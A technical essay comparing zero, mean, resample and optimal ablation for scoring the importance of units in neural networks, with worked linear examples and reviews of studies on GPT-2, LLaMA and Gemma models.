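A mean can cause the same bias if it comes from too few inputs. The post reports that the score of a well-known GPT-2 small circuit rose as more prompts went into the mean, and suggests that a noisy mean pushes the model toward particular wrong answers. The linear case agrees. A mean of n independent draws has covariance Σ/n, so

Δ = (1 + 1/n)·tr(WΣWᵀ).

When n = 1, this is resample ablation. When n = 4, the excess over true mean ablation is 25%, and for large n it disappears.

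Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use a scale to describe the difference between mean and resample ablation. They study neurons that carry a language model's judgment of whether a statement is true. On this scale, +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matched statement of the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. Mean ablation puts the neuron near 0 on average, though not for every pair of statements. Resample ablation should give the neuron whatever value it has on the other input. If a neuron has two typical values, a single draw therefore tends either to preserve the signal or to invert it.

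So the objection is right about the size of a resample score, which includes any error caused by misleading replacement values. It doesn't apply to a score of zero, because if swapping the unit's values never changes the output, the replacements have caused no error.

### Averaging the scores or averaging the outputs

The score from a single draw depends on which replacement is drawn. In the two-input classifier, for example, the loss is either zero or infinity. Averaging the scores over many draws reduces this sampling error. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses 12 draws for each random replacement and reports the remaining sampling error separately from the uncertainty from the choice of inputs.

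Averaging over more draws doesn't remove the factor of two. The average converges to 2·tr(WΣWᵀ), because each draw still gives the model one particular value, and errors in opposite directions add up once squared.

You can instead average the model's *outputs* over all draws of x′ and then compute the loss. In the linear case, the averaged output is Wμ + b(x), the same as under mean ablation, so the gap falls to tr(WΣWᵀ). In the two-input classifier, half the draws give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), so the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the loss is log 2, which is due only to the lost information. The squaring example still scores 0. For additive models in general, the gap is Var(f(A)), which is never higher than the score from either mean or resample ablation.

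This takes many runs for every input, and the averaged output may be one that the network couldn't produce with any single value in the unit's place. It also doesn't reliably remove the second kind of spoofing. In the model that outputs B + (A − B)², half the draws leave the output correct and the other half raise it by 4, whichever sign s has. Because the errors are all positive, they don't cancel, and the averaged output is too high by 2. This gives a score of 4, compared with 1 for mean ablation.

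## What does optimal ablation add?

Optimal ablation replaces a unit's value with the constant that does the least damage. The +1/−1 unit that feeds a squaring step scored 1 under mean ablation. It scores 0 under optimal ablation, which fixes it at +1 or −1 (both work equally well).

Li and Janson arrive at optimal ablation by asking how well the model could have performed on a task, at best, without the unit. Most of this question restates the rules for the loss gap and for a total ablation: the full model's own output is the standard of comparison, the weights stay fixed, and the replacement value carries no information about the input. The new requirement is that the replacement give the best possible performance. Many replacements follow the earlier rules, and the least damaging one comes closest to measuring the effect of the unit's absence alone.

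With Δ(a) again standing for the loss gap at a constant a, the optimal constant and its score are

a* = argmin_a Δ(a), Δ_opt = Δ(a*),

where argmin_a means the value of a that makes Δ(a) smallest.

Li and Janson point out that some pruning methods already did something similar to optimal ablation. These methods rescale a block's output to γA(x) + β and push γ towards zero during training. Once γ reaches zero, the block outputs the constant β, which training has adjusted to reduce the pruned network's loss. However, these methods were not meant to measure the block's importance.

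### No total ablation scores lower

The proof takes only a few lines. Any total ablation draws a replacement value R from some distribution, independently of the input. In resample ablation R is A(x′), and in zero and mean ablation R is the same every time. Because R is independent of x, the inputs that happen to be paired with a particular value a are a fair sample of all inputs, so their average gap is Δ(a). The overall score is the average of these gaps over the possible values of R:

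Δ = E[Δ(R)] ≥ Δ(a*) = Δ_opt.

The inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. Randomness in the replacement therefore never helps.

A unit that scores zero under mean or resample ablation must also score zero under optimal ablation. Optimal ablation therefore avoids every false positive that either of the other two tests avoids, including the one for the always-10 unit.

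The proof requires R to be independent of x. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from an input matched to x, so the value can still carry information about x, and the score can be lower than Δ_opt. The proof also assumes that each run of the network uses a single replacement value and that the loss is computed from that run's output. It doesn't apply if you average the outputs of many resampled runs before computing the loss.

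Every total ablation deletes the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the whole excess Δ − Δ_opt to spoofing. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that Δ_opt itself comes only from lost information.

### When the mean is already the best constant

With squared loss and a fixed matrix W after the unit, the mean minimises Δ(a), so optimal ablation adds nothing. Li and Janson note that the matrix may even vary from input to input, as long as it is independent of the unit's output. To see what happens when it isn't, suppose

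M(x; a) = W(x)a + b(x),

where W(x) and b(x) can both depend on the input. Fixing the unit at a changes the output by W(x)(a − A(x)), and b(x) cancels as before. So

Δ(a) = E‖W(x)(a − A(x))‖².

The gradient with respect to a is 2E[W(x)ᵀW(x)(a − A(x))]. Setting it to zero gives

a* = (E[WᵀW])⁻¹ E[WᵀW·A].

(If E[WᵀW] has no inverse, then there is some direction in the unit's output that later computation ignores on every input, and you can choose the constant freely along that direction.)

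If W is independent of A, the last factor splits into E[WᵀW]·μ, and a* = μ. For a unit that outputs a single number and affects a single number, with slope w(x), the formula becomes

a* = E[w²A] / E[w²].

This is an average of the unit's values in which each input counts in proportion to its squared slope. Inputs where the model is sensitive to the unit pull the constant towards the value that the unit has there. The distance from the ordinary mean, and the amount by which the score falls, are

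a* − μ = cov(w², A) / E[w²]

Δ_mean − Δ_opt = cov(w², A)² / E[w²].

Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the slope is 1 when it outputs 0 and 3 when it outputs 2. Then

Δ(a) = ½[a² + 9(a − 2)²].

An error on the second kind of input adds nine times as much loss as the same error on the first kind, so the best constant is close to 2. The formula gives a* = 9/5 = 1.8.

| Test | Value put in | Loss gap | Unit's average contribution to the output |
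|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 0 or 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | 0 or 2, at random | 10 | 2 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Optimal ablation | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The optimal constant and its loss gap are both 1.8 only by coincidence. By Li and Janson's argument, at least 3.2 of the 5 points under mean ablation come from spoofing, as do at least 8.2 of the 10 under resampling.

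Optimal ablation therefore doesn't preserve the baseline offset. The unit's average output is 1, but the optimal constant is 1.8. Optimal ablation also changes the model's average output, because it raises the unit's average contribution from 3 to 3.6. A constant of 1.5 would keep the average contribution at 3, but its loss gap is 2.25. For a unit that varies, only mean ablation keeps the offset and removes the variation.

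The mean can also fail when the slope is the same everywhere, if the loss isn't squared error. Suppose a unit outputs +1 on 90% of inputs and −1 on the rest, and a classifier gives the label "yes" a probability of 99% after +1 and 1% after −1. The log-odds of "yes" are 4.6 times the unit's output. Mean ablation replaces that output with 0.8, so the classifier gives "yes" about 97.5% on every input, which is too high now that it can't tell the inputs apart. Under KL divergence, the best fixed prediction is the average of the full model's probabilities, 89.2%, which requires a constant of about 0.46. Using this constant instead of the mean reduces the loss gap from 0.37 to 0.29.

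### Finding the constant by gradient descent

In a trained network the slope depends on a as well as on x, and there is no formula for a*. So Li and Janson use stochastic gradient descent, starting from the unit's mean over the task's prompts. At each step they estimate Δ(a) on a small batch of prompts and move a slightly in the direction that lowers the estimate. The network's weights don't change.

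A transformer unit outputs a vector at every token position, so we have to decide how many constants to fit. When Li and Janson test single heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, they fit a separate constant for each position that every prompt reaches, and one shared constant for all later positions. They share it because few prompts reach those positions. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average would come from that prompt alone, so it would carry information about the input. They leave the first position unchanged because it always holds the same padding token.

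For an attention head, they fit the 64 numbers that go into its output matrix instead of the 768 that come out. The constant can therefore write only in directions that the head can write in, though it can still take a value that the head never produces.

The best constants are harder to find for a circuit, a small set of connections that is supposed to perform a task by itself. To score a circuit, you ablate everything outside it at once, and the best constant for one unit depends on what else you have ablated. Search methods that try thousands of candidate circuits can't refit all the constants for each one. Li and Janson instead adjust the constants and the choice of connections in the same training run. During this search a connection may carry a blend of its real value and the constant, so they update a constant only where it fully replaces the real value. Otherwise the constant would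 drift towards whatever works best in a blend. For the final score they discard these constants and train new ones, starting from the means, for 10,000 batches at a learning rate of 0.002.

Here they use one constant per unit, shared across all positions and all ablated connections from that unit. Giving each connection its own constant would still convey nothing about the input, but they worry it might increase the model's computational capacity.

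A fitted constant should be tested on prompts that were not used to fit it. Li and Janson did this in an experiment on factual recall, where they replaced the words that name a subject with a constant. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the remaining 40%.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a simpler procedure:

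- They start each constant at the unit's mean over the task's data and fit it with only that unit ablated.
- They use an initial learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 20 prompts, for at most 1,000 steps.
- Every 50 steps they compute the loss on a separate validation set. If it hasn't improved for 150 steps, they stop and keep the best constant so far.

Mueller and colleagues then use these constants as the replacement values when they search for circuits. This saves a lot of computation, but it departs from Li and Janson's definition. They choose each constant with only one unit ablated, and it may not be the best constant when hundreds are. They also minimise the loss on the task's correct answers rather than the distance from the full model's outputs.

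Even so, they call optimal ablation intractable for larger models. They left out any method that took over a week to run, and they report results with optimal constants only for their three smallest models, the largest of which has half a billion parameters. The compute required may also be why *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists optimal ablation as an option but uses the mean for its check.

### A constant that still misleads

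Sometimes every constant is misleading. Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the next step outputs 1 if it receives more than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Replacing the unit with any constant makes the model always output 1 or always output 0, so it is wrong on half the inputs and Δ_opt = 0.5. A sensible guess without the unit's information would be 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. Half of Δ_opt therefore still comes from spoofing. Averaging the model's outputs over many resampled runs gives an error of 0.25, which is lower than Δ_opt.

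Li and Janson acknowledge this and expect it when a unit normally conveys strong and exact information, because there may be no single value that is a good compromise between different inputs. The problem also arises when two units have to match. In the model that outputs B + (A − B)², no constant in place of A scores below 1, even though B alone carries the whole signal.

So Δ_opt is better read as an upper bound on the damage from lost information, no higher than the bound from any other total ablation. A score of zero shows that some constant can replace the unit on these inputs, but a score above zero may still be a false positive.

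When one constant isn't enough, Li and Janson suggest fitting several and using whichever gives the lowest loss on each input. Two constants, 0 and 1, reproduce the threshold model exactly. This result would support the claim that the unit only sorts inputs into two classes. The method is no longer a total ablation, because the choice of constant depends on the input.

Another worry is that the fitted constant may be a value that the unit never produces, like the 1.8 above. Chan and colleagues made this complaint about zero and mean ablation. Li and Janson answer that an unfamiliar value isn't misleading if later computation responds to it as it would to the real one. That seems right, because the loss gap measures exactly that response.​

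The harder question is why the loss is low.

### Fallbacks that the model doesn't normally use

A fitted constant might lower the loss by activating another mechanism. In the dropout example from Chan and colleagues, optimal ablation would fix module M2 at or near zero, because the model then uses module M3 instead. Optimal ablation would therefore fail to detect M2's role, just as zero and mean ablation do.

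Li and Janson concede that their method may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. They argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. This argument rests on plausibility, and there is evidence against relying on it. Kousar and Zia cite a finding by Makelov and colleagues that replacing part of an activation can change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that carries the feature. The argument is weakest for models trained with dropout, which Li and Janson expect to spread redundant computation across many units.

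This failure makes a unit look less important than it is. It can't produce a false positive, but it means a score of zero shows only that the model can perform as well without the unit's information, not that the model normally doesn't use it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes the opposite approach and looks for the worst case. The method splits a model's weight matrices into simple subcomponents and estimates how much each one matters on each input. If a subcomponent doesn't matter, scaling it down by any amount should leave the output intact. The paper tests this with random amounts and with amounts optimized by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. A dormant fallback is much less likely to pass this test, because it would have to work for every partial ablation as well as the complete one. But the worst-case test brings back the false positive from squaring,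 because it can scale the +1/−1 unit down to zero.

### Overfitting and getting stuck

With enough constants, fitting them could amount to retraining the model for the task. Li and Janson reply that optimal ablation only removes computation, since a constant can't transform anything. This is convincing for a single unit. In the linear case with a fixed W, the constant fitted to n inputs is their average. Its expected gap is (1 − 1/n)·tr(WΣWᵀ) on those inputs and (1 + 1/n)·tr(WΣWᵀ) on new ones, so with 100 inputs each differs from tr(WΣWᵀ) by only 1%.

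Testing a circuit can involve fitting many constants at once. In GPT-2 small, one constant for every head and MLP block comes to more than 18,000 numbers, which act as new biases for the components that remain. Li and Janson therefore compared the circuits they found with random circuits of similar size, using fitted constants for both. On sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model had to complete, random circuits had an average loss of 2.72, against 0.18 for the circuit they found. On a second task, completing a range of years, the random circuits averaged 0.90 and the circuit they found had a loss of 0.03.

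So constants alone can't make an arbitrary set of connections do the task, but they do help. On the first task, random circuits had a loss of 4.53 with mean ablation, and the fitted constants reduced it by 40%. Li and Janson trained the constants for only 200 batches in this comparison, although a smaller check suggested that more training wouldn't help the random circuits much. The test rules out the extreme version of the objection, that the constants account for all of a circuit's low loss, but they may still account for some of it.

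Small datasets need more care. One task in *MIB* has only 110 training questions, so 1,000 steps with batches of 20 would use each question about 180 times. Early stopping on the validation set is a reasonable safeguard against overfitting in that case.

Gradient descent can also stop at a poor constant. Suppose the next step squares the value of the +1/−1 unit, so that Δ(a) = (a² − 1)². The mean, a = 0, is then a local maximum of the damage, where the slope is zero. Gradient descent that starts there never moves, and it gives a score of 1 when the correct score is 0. In practice, a mean estimated from a finite sample would be slightly off zero, so gradient descent would move. But from a = 0.01, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 still gives a score of about 0.6 after 1,000 steps.

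Li and Janson report that gradient descent finds constants that do much better than zero or the mean. This is good evidence that it usually improves on them, but not that it reaches a*. An easy precaution is to start from several points, including zero, the mean, and a few values the unit actually produces. The best of the unit's own values can't do worse than those values do on average, and that average estimates the resample score.

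Overfitting and poor optimisation both produce a constant that is worse than a*, so apart from sampling error, the score on held-out data is too high. A low held-out score is therefore trustworthy even if the training was poor, while a high one might only mean that the search for a good constant failed.

### Measuring against the correct answers

A loss gap can be negative when it is measured against the correct answers, as the noise unit's was, but not when measured against the full model's own outputs. Optimal ablation makes a negative gap more likely because it chooses constants to minimize the loss.

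Suppose a model's outputs on some task are all too high by 1, so its squared loss against the correct answers is 1. The always-10 unit adds directly to the output. Fixing it at 9 corrects every answer, so it gets a loss gap of −1 even though it carries no information. Another unit adds +1 or −1, and that information is necessary for the task. Fixing this unit at its best constant, −1, removes the model's constant error but loses the signal, so the loss stays at 1 and the unit scores 0. If the loss were measured against the full model's outputs instead, the two units would correctly score 0 and 1.

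*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a related effect in transformers, without any fitting. Its method identifies the components behind a particular prediction. When everything else was set to zero, the model still made that prediction in 33% of cases, compared with 3% when everything else was resampled. The paper's explanation is that zeroing also removes the components that lower the predicted token's score, so that score can be higher than in the intact model. Fitting a constant to the correct answers would favor values that have the same effect.

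Li and Janson give two reasons to measure against the full model. The first is that a model may be less accurate on one task because of a tradeoff that improves its accuracy on others, and a description of how it works should include the parts responsible for that. The second is practical. Estimating the gap takes fewer prompts, because the full model supplies a probability for every possible next word, while a text shows only one next word at each point. Both are good reasons if the aim is to explain what the model does.

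The constants in *MIB* could have this problem, since Mueller and colleagues fit them to the correct answers. The effect on their results is limited, because they use the constants only to choose which connections go into a circuit. They score the finished circuit with counterfactual ablation.

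## Which inputs define the constant, and when does the constant matter?

A unit can be constant on one set of inputs and vary on another, so its score depends on which inputs supply the replacement value. Suppose a unit outputs 10 when the text is Python code and 0 otherwise, and the model adds that value directly to its output. Over a set of Python prompts, the unit's mean is 10. Over mixed text, a fifth of it Python, its mean is 2. With squared loss, the loss gaps are:

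| Constant put in | Loss gap on Python prompts | Loss gap on mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (mean over Python prompts) | 0 | 80 |
| 2 (mean over mixed text) | 64 | 16 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 |

On the Python prompts, this unit scores either 0 or 64 under mean ablation, depending on which inputs the mean is computed over. The always-10 unit would score 0 with either mean. No test that uses only Python prompts can distinguish the two units, because both output 10 on every one of those prompts.

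The unit's mean over the reference distribution, ν, is just another constant to put into the linear formula. With μ and Σ taken over the prompts used to measure the loss,

Δ = ‖W(μ − ν)‖² + tr(WΣWᵀ).

The first term comes from how the prompts under study, as a group, differ from the reference distribution, and it disappears if the two are the same. The second term comes from differences among those prompts.

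Resample ablation also depends on the choice of inputs. If the replacement values come from other Python prompts, the unit scores 0. If they come from the mixed text, four out of five draws are 0, and the score on Python prompts is 80. If only 1% of the text were Python, nearly every draw would be 0, and resampling would be almost the same as zero ablation. The optimal constant is 10 when fitted on Python prompts and 2 when fitted on the mixed text, and it gives the lowest loss only on the distribution used to fit it.

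### Leaving out what every example shares

This dependence can be useful. Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, look for circuits in a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google. They place sparse autoencoders at intervals along the residual stream and optimize a binary mask that keeps some of the learned features and ablates the rest. They use mean ablation because they want their circuits to include only what changes between examples of a task. In their code task, the features that signal Python are the same in every example, so the mask can drop them while their average values stay in place. With zero ablation, the mask would have to keep every feature the task needs, including those that all tasks need.

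That's a good reason if the question is how the model tells one code example from another. But the remaining features do the task only because the ablation supplies average values for Python code. Someone who wants to know why the model continues a file in Python rather than French would have to look among the features the mask dropped.

In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. They prefer mean and resample ablation for narrow tasks because both keep whatever is constant across the chosen distribution, such as generic grammar processing. They also compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were identical. A unit's score in one of those studies is therefore hard to compare with its score in another.

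Sometimes the choice of reference distribution makes little difference. In the task where GPT-2 small has to work out who received the apple, every prompt repeats one of its two names. An alternative reference set fills the same templates with three different names, so none repeats. A unit that signalled only that a name had appeared twice would be constant on the task, so it would score 0 when replaced by its mean over the task's prompts, but it could score highly when replaced by its mean over the three-name prompts. Li and Janson found that the average loss gap across all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks was 0.0405 with the task mean and 0.0412 with the three-name mean. The choice could still matter for a few units without changing the average much.

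The proportions of cases in the reference distribution matter too. Suppose a unit outputs +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the model adds this directly to its output. Over a balanced set, the unit's mean is 0 and its score is 1. If 99% of the statements are true, its mean is 0.98 and its score is only about 0.04. The unit still separates true from false perfectly, but the set contains very few false statements on which the ablated model could go wrong.

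Now suppose you take the mean from a set in which 75% of the statements are true and apply it to a balanced set. The replacement value is 0.5, which isn't neutral between the two classes. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where +1 is a neuron's normal value, true statements end up at +0.5 and false ones at −0.5. The score is 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from the mismatch between the two sets.

### A mean for each token position

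In a language model a unit has an output at every token position, so you also have to decide whether to average over positions. Suppose a unit outputs the position number, from 1 to 5 in a five-token prompt, whatever the text. The mean over all positions is 3. If the model adds the unit's value to its output at each position, replacing the unit's output with this mean gives a score of 2, the variance of the numbers 1 to 5. With a separate mean for each position, the replacement always equals the unit's output and the score is 0.

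Both scores are correct. Later layers may well need the position number, for example to attend to the previous token, but at any given position that number is the same for every text. A per-position mean tests whether the output depends on differences between prompts, while a pooled mean also tests for differences between positions in the same prompt. If "information about the input" means information about the text, this unit is a false positive under the pooled mean.

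When Li and Janson mean-ablate single units, they use per-position means computed from 20,000 sampled prompts. This is straightforward for their year-completion task, where all prompts have the same length. The prompts with two names vary in length, so few of them reach the late positions. Li and Janson share one fitted constant across those positions for this reason, but the per-position means have the same problem. If only the longest prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own value, so mean ablation changes nothing at the position where the model makes its prediction. If two prompts reach it, half of each replacement is still the prompt's own value. This can make a unit look less important than it is.

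(Prompts built from templates will often tie for longest. The mean then averages over their names, but it may still identify the template.)

Li and Janson apply the same fix here, using a single pooled mean from the length of the shortest prompt onwards, so the test again counts position as information at those positions. They also exempt the first position from zero ablation, so their zero-ablation scores leave out any damage from removing a head's fixed output there.

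The leak is an extreme case of what happens with any mean taken within groups, such as positions, templates or programming languages. Replacing a unit's output with the average for the current input's group preserves whatever can be inferred about the input from its group. In the linear case, only the variance within groups counts towards the score. On the mixed text, the Python unit scores 16 with one overall mean, but 0 with separate means for Python and other text. As the groups get smaller, more of the unit's information survives, until each prompt is its own group and the ablation does nothing.

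Grouping by position makes most sense when the prompts share a template, so that each position always has the same role. One extra word can break this alignment. Li and Janson compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The "not" moves every later word along by one, so "a" in the first sentence lines up with "not" in the second, "city" with "a", and so on.

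They argue that studying ordinary text instead of synthetic prompts will require methods that ignore position. In their circuit experiments, they therefore give optimal ablation one constant for all positions, while mean ablation keeps a separate mean for each position. This puts optimal ablation at a disadvantage, so any advantage it shows is more convincing. They initialize the constant to an average that excludes the first several positions, since early positions may have unusual effects.

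Using a separate mean for each position doesn't solve the mean's other problems. Morcos and colleagues computed a separate mean for each image location, but they still found that fixing units of an image classifier at their means did more damage than fixing them at zero.

### When the constant is what you want to measure

The constant affects the output, but a test that always preserves it can't measure that effect. The model has to compute the Python unit's 10 from the text, even though it looks like a bias term on Python prompts. Without it, every output on those prompts would be wrong by 10. Such a test gives the unit a score of 0, which isn't much use to someone who wants to know how the model adapts its output to Python.

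A high zero-ablation score can therefore be a correct answer to a different question. For a given task, the main choices answer these questions:

- *Zero*: how far does the output move if the unit contributes nothing at all and nobody corrects for the loss?
- *The mean over general text*: how much does the output depend on what the unit signals about these prompts, including what they have in common?
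- *The mean over the task's prompts*: how much does the output depend on what varies within the task?
- *A per-position mean over the task's prompts*: how much does the output depend on what varies between prompts at the same position?

On Python prompts, the Python unit scores 100, 64, 0 and 0 on these tests.

To measure a constant that is specific to a task, it is usually better to replace the unit's value with its mean over general text than with zero. The mean keeps any offset the unit has on all text, so a unit that always outputs 10 still scores 0, and it removes what is specific to the task. Zero does this only if it is close to the unit's usual value, as it is for many sparse features.

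Zero ablation is the right test for someone who plans to delete a unit and leave all other weights unchanged, since that is what the test does. But the score doesn't isolate the constant's own contribution, because removing the constant can also block another unit's signal, as it did at the neuron with a threshold of 9.

### Turning reasoning heads off completely

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, defend zero ablation as a test of complete removal. They compare a language model's circuits before and after further training that teaches it to reason step by step, and call the attention heads that appear only in the later circuits "reasoning heads". They set groups of about five to ten heads to zero and test the model on maths competition problems and science questions.

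In their appendix, they split a head's output into μ and δ and acknowledge that zero ablation removes both. They want to know what happens if a group of heads is "completely turned off". They treat a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, and they accept that mean ablation is often preferable when prompts are tightly controlled.

They also argue on practical grounds that mean ablation needs a reference distribution that matches the prompts in position and structure, but open-ended maths problems vary in length, content and stage of reasoning. The 500th token might set up an equation in one solution and check the answer in another. In a pilot, they tried per-position means on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with problems from the AMC, an American maths competition. They ablated five reasoning heads and, separately, five heads from the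 base model's circuits. The score fell from about 60 to about 50 in both cases, so mean ablation barely separated the two groups.

Finding a good reference distribution is hard, but the pilot is weak evidence against mean ablation. If the two groups matter equally, mean ablation should produce equal drops. A test can also separate two groups for the wrong reason, as zero ablation does when it ranks the always-10 unit above an informative one.

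Park and colleagues' main results for the same model, which all use zero ablation, don't separate the groups cleanly either. The scores are percentages. AIME is a harder maths competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
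| Base-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the reasoning heads did more damage than zeroing the base-model heads on the two AIME tests, but less on GPQA and AMC. The differences are also small. The AMC scores are all multiples of 1/83 to within rounding, which suggests the test has 83 problems. The gap between 59.0 and 53.0 is then probably five problems. The AIME gaps look like one and two problems out of 30. The model samples its answers at random, so gaps of this size could easily be chance.

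On AMC, the two groups lost about 7 and 13 points under zero ablation, and about 10 points each under mean ablation. These results give no sign that removing offsets caused most of the damage, but one small pilot isn't enough to rule it out.

Zeroing the trivia heads, which come from a circuit for answering trivia questions, reduced all four scores to 0. By Nanda's argument, removing a large offset would damage every task, but the same collapse would occur if these heads did something that every task needs, such as keeping track of grammar. Mean ablation could help distinguish these explanations even with an imperfect reference distribution. If replacing the heads' outputs with their means restored most of the performance, the offset would be the likely cause. Otherwise the cause would remain unclear, because a poor mean can do damage of its own. In the seven-billion-parameter version of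 the model, zeroing a group of trivia heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40 to 50 and lowered the AMC score only from 81.9 to 79.5, so removing trivia heads doesn't always cause a collapse.

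## How much do the scores change in trained networks?

The largest measured difference between zero and mean ablation comes from a few individual numbers in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that many language models have a few entries in the stream, which they call massive activations, that are about a thousand or more times larger than the median entry. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a text has at most four of them, always in the same two places in the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median entry is about 0.2.

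### Numbers that act as biases

Massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. If the model's output were linear in this activation, the squared offset would make up 99.7% of the activation's zero-ablation score.

Sun and colleagues replaced these numbers in the layer where they first appear, once with zero and once with their means over 100 texts, and ran the later layers as usual. They measured average accuracy on five sets of questions and perplexity, a standard score for next-token prediction. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that guessed evenly among n tokens would score n. The perplexities here are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

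| Value put in | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting a few entries to zero ruined both models, but setting them to their means changed almost nothing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no damage.

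The damage is so large because attention depends on the massive activations. In the layers after they appear, heads attend mostly to the tokens that hold them. Those tokens add nearly the same value to the heads' output at every position, so they act as a bias. Without the massive activations, the heads presumably attend to other tokens instead.

The values vary slightly, although Sun and colleagues conclude that they don't depend on the input. The experiment shows that later layers don't need this variation, but it doesn't remove the information carried by a massive activation's position. In LLaMA2-7B, that position can depend on the text, because one of the tokens where massive activations appear is the first full stop or line break. The experiment changed the value only where a massive activation had already appeared, so the token's position was still available to later layers. This doesn't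 apply to LLaMA2-13B, where massive activations appear only at the first token.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. They included the special start-of-text token, which the original experiment had left out, and used one mean for the first position and another for all later positions. These are some of their WikiText perplexities:

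| Model | Full model | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 256,000. Losing information can't explain a perplexity of 10²⁴. The zeros must have made the model assign very high probability to wrong tokens, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

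By contrast, zeroing massive activations does almost no harm in Gemma-3-12B or GPT-2. Owen and colleagues looked for a property that separates the models that collapse from those that don't, and found only a weak pattern with exceptions. So the zero-ablation score depends on how much later layers rely on the offset, as well as on the offset's size.

### Maths heads and universal heads

Other evidence can sometimes show whether a high zero-ablation score reflects an offset or information. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that a model needs for one skill. They set random groups of heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, measured accuracy each time, and estimated each head's effect with a regression that assumes only a few heads matter. This took as few as 100 evaluations, while testing all 1,024 heads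 separately would take 1,024.

Zeroing the five heads ranked highest for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 40.6 percentage points over three runs (standard deviation 6.8 points).

Offsets probably cause little of this damage. Two of the five heads account for about 35 points of the drop by themselves. Earlier research on arithmetic in the same model found that one of these two heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Those numbers change from problem to problem, so an average shouldn't be able to replace them, and mean ablation should do a lot of damage too. Zeroing all five heads also lowered the average score on four general tests by only 1.0 point, whereas by Nanda's argument, removing a large offset should damage every task.

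But Bair and colleagues had already set aside the heads most likely to be false positives, which they call universal heads because zeroing any one of them damages many skills at once. Zeroing one such head in the second layer lowered accuracy by 81 points on maths, 63 on coding and 38 on the general tests. The model often repeated a single sentence or returned the same code for every question. Another universal head, in the first layer, attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text token, so most of its output should be the same vector on every text.

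The universal heads may compute something that every task needs, or later layers may just depend on the heads' offsets. Mean ablation would help distinguish these explanations. The evidence about the five maths heads doesn't help here, because it relies on their effects being specific to one task.

### A head that drives a feature only under zero ablation

In May 2026, someone working in their spare time on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, almost reported a connection that disappeared under mean ablation. They were trying to find which attention head in layer 12 drives a feature that becomes active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer. They used 2,000 artificial sequences as test prompts, in which a token A is followed by B, and A then appears again.

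| Head ablated | Change in the feature with zero | Change in the feature with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation alone, head 3 looks like the obvious source of the feature. With mean ablation, no head lowers the feature at all.

The experimenter cautions that the result comes from one layer of one model, that the effect sizes come from a single run, and that the experiment did not include resample ablation or a test on natural text. They add that the mean-ablation result could also arise because many heads each contribute a little, or because other heads can take over when one is missing.

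These percentages also call for caution because they are signed changes, which can cancel across prompts. If the feature's activation rose in proportion to the head's output, replacing that output with its mean would leave the feature's average unchanged, however much information the head supplied. The figures are therefore good evidence that most of the 57% came from the offset, but weak evidence that head 3 gives the feature no information about the input. Testing that would require comparing the feature's activation with and without the ablation on each prompt. Ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30% under both tests, so the setup can detect at least some effects that survive mean ablation.

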